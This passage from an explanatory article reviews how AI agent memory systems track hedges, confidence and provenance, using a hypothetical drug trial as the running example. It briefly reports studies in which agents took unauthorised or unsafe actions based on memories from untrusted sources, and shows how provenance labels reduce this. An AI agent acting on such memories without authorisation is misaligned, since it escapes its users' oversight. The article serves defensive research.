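| The abstract, with "may" | 0.5 | 0.70 | – |
| The hospital's announcement | 0.8 | 0.94 | – |
| A website copying the announcement | 0.8 | 0.988 | – |
| A second copy | 0.8 | 0.99 | – |
| A large trial that finds no benefit | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.90 |

The abstract's strength of 0.5 becomes 0.70, the lowest value a new entry can start with. Three sources that add no evidence then raise the value to its maximum because the formula treats every source as independent, although the probability was 64% under the earlier assumptions. The final drop to 0.25 depends just as little on the quality of the evidence, since one careless web page that denied the effect would also have caused it. Liao and colleagues state that the values are confidence scores for ranking and updating, not calibrated probabilities.

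The approach still helped agents in tests. On simulated household tasks, BeliefMem succeeded 59.9% of the time with half the available memory data and 58.7% with all of it, compared with 54.0% for the best other system. Keeping only the most likely explanation for each question reduced success to 28.7%. Success was 51.8% with all the explanations kept but their values hidden, so most of the gain came from keeping the alternatives visible.

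BeliefMem's advantage was smaller on questions about long conversations. With GPT-4o mini, its average score for overlap with the correct answers was 42.4, compared with the 41.0 that Mem0's developers reported for their system. Ranking conclusions by value is useful, since the true one ended up highest in 88% of 211 cases with one clear answer.

Other systems use the values to separate provisional entries from settled ones. *REAL* (2026) has a model assign lower confidence to statements containing "might", "perhaps" or "maybe", and treats only entries above a threshold as core evidence. *PreCoMem* (2026) labels each entry as a hypothesis or a fact, and promotes a hypothesis to a fact when its support crosses a threshold. Promotion is permanent, and later contradictions only lower the entry's weight. A claim that was promoted and later retracted would therefore keep the label "fact", whereas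 in a status record it would become provisional again.

### Recording where a memory came from

BeliefMem would need provenance to recognise that the two websites had copied the hospital. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, describe a memory that several agents share, with links from each entry to the sources and earlier entries behind it. The system uses these links to calculate how much an agent should trust the entry:

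trust = S × I × F × P × V × A, limited to the range 0 to 1.

S is the lowest trust rating among the original sources. I starts at 1 and falls if any of them is untrusted, private or withdrawn. F falls each time an agent rewrites the information. P is 1 if the agent may read the entry and 0 otherwise. V is a bonus for highly trusted sources, and A is the reliability of the agent that wrote the entry.

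Suppose one agent reads the abstract on drug X and another summarises its note. The system subtracts 0.10 for a summary and 0.03 for a further step away from the source, so F is 1 − 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.87. With a source rating of 0.80, no bonus and the default A of 0.95, the trust is 0.80 × 1 × 0.87 × 1 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.66.

MAP-Graph requires a trust of at least 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for an ordinary action and 0.85 for a high-risk one, so an agent could use the summary to answer a question but would have to ask a person before changing a patient's treatment. If the developers later marked the abstract as untrusted, I would fall to 0.25 and the trust to 0.17. The links would carry this change to every summary that depended on the abstract.

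Wang and colleagues tested MAP-Graph on 2,700 synthetic tasks. It made the exact right decision in 72.7% of them, compared with 51.1% for the best alternative, and allowed an unsafe action in 1.5%. An alternative that checked each entry's own labels without following the links between entries allowed unsafe actions in 20.8%. The links don't explain all of that difference, because MAP-Graph combines several safeguards that the alternatives lacked. Each method ran only once, and the trust ratings came with the tasks, whereas a real developer would have to assign them.

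The calculation also leaves out how tentative the claim was. Trust in the summary on drug X is 0.66 whether the second agent wrote "may lower" or "lowers". A pipeline that calculates trust from provenance needs a separate field for how certain the claim is.

*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out that the sources a model attaches to a memory may omit earlier evidence that supports the memory. A model may also combine facts that are each supported into a claim that they don't support. For example, one record might show that a patient took drug X and another that the patient didn't relapse, but together they don't show that the drug prevented a relapse.

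Zhan and colleagues tested a simpler form of provenance. A model found the message that best supported each memory, and the software labelled the memory with that message's source (user, assistant or tool). In the full test, these labels reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%. A few well-chosen labels may therefore be enough when the main question is who made a claim.

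### How readers respond to hedged answers

People also have to decide how much to rely on claims they haven't checked. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered experiment in which 404 participants answered medical questions with or without the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that they accepted fewer wrong answers but still accepted some.

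Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. The "may" in a medical abstract is also impersonal, so keeping it doesn't guarantee that readers will notice it. A patient leaflet could instead give the reason for the doubt, such as "Only one small trial has tested this."

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. When people saw the model's usual explanations, they overestimated the accuracy of its answers. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's confidence, people's confidence moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

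Rewording a model's answers to match its confidence helps only to the extent that its confidence is accurate. If the model consistently repeats a false claim, the rewording will make the error more convincing. Zhou and colleagues, who traced the bias against hedges to preference data, also found that people rely heavily on answers with no marker of certainty, so leaving the markers out isn't neutral either.

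Hedging every answer can also lead people to reject correct advice. Suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions with help from a system that is right on 80 of them. They accept 90% of its plain answers and 60% of its hedged ones, whether or not those answers are right, and give the opposite answer when they reject its advice. They would get 74 questions right if the system stated every answer plainly, but only 56 if it hedged every answer.

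| Answers that the system hedges | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| All 100 | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| Only the 20 wrong ones | 72 | 8 | 80 |

If the system's answer has a chance p of being right, and a hedge lowers acceptance from a to b, the reader's chance of being correct changes by

(a − b)(1 − 2p).

Readers who respond to a hedge by believing the opposite of the claim benefit only when the claim has less than a 50% chance of being true, so they will do worse if the chance is 64%. The hedge is still accurate, but it helps only if readers check the claim or put less weight on it. A hedged answer should therefore also indicate what would settle the question, such as a larger trial.

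### Handing over a claim

These findings suggest a short procedure for passing a claim to a memory system, another agent or a reader.

1. **Keep the original sentence.** Store it verbatim beside any summary, with a link to the source. Du likewise recommends keeping raw records, because repeated summaries lose rare but important details.
2. **Put the doubt in the claim and in a field.** Write "may lower relapse, according to one trial of 60 patients", and store the source, certainty and date separately so that a program can check them. If sources disagree, keep a record for each.
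3. **Compare before acting.** Check the stored claim against the original sentence, and look for a retraction or newer evidence. For a plan, check whether it has happened.
4. **Ask what else supports the decision.** Trace repeated claims back to their origin and count each origin once.
5. **Get a second source when a mistake would be costly.** This applies when the decision rests on a single memory, even a confidently worded one. The second source should have its own evidence. If there isn't one, the agent should pass the decision to a person.

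To answer a general question about drug X, an agent needs only the first three steps and can report the small trial with its hedge. Before changing a patient's prescription, the agent should look for another trial and have a doctor decide.
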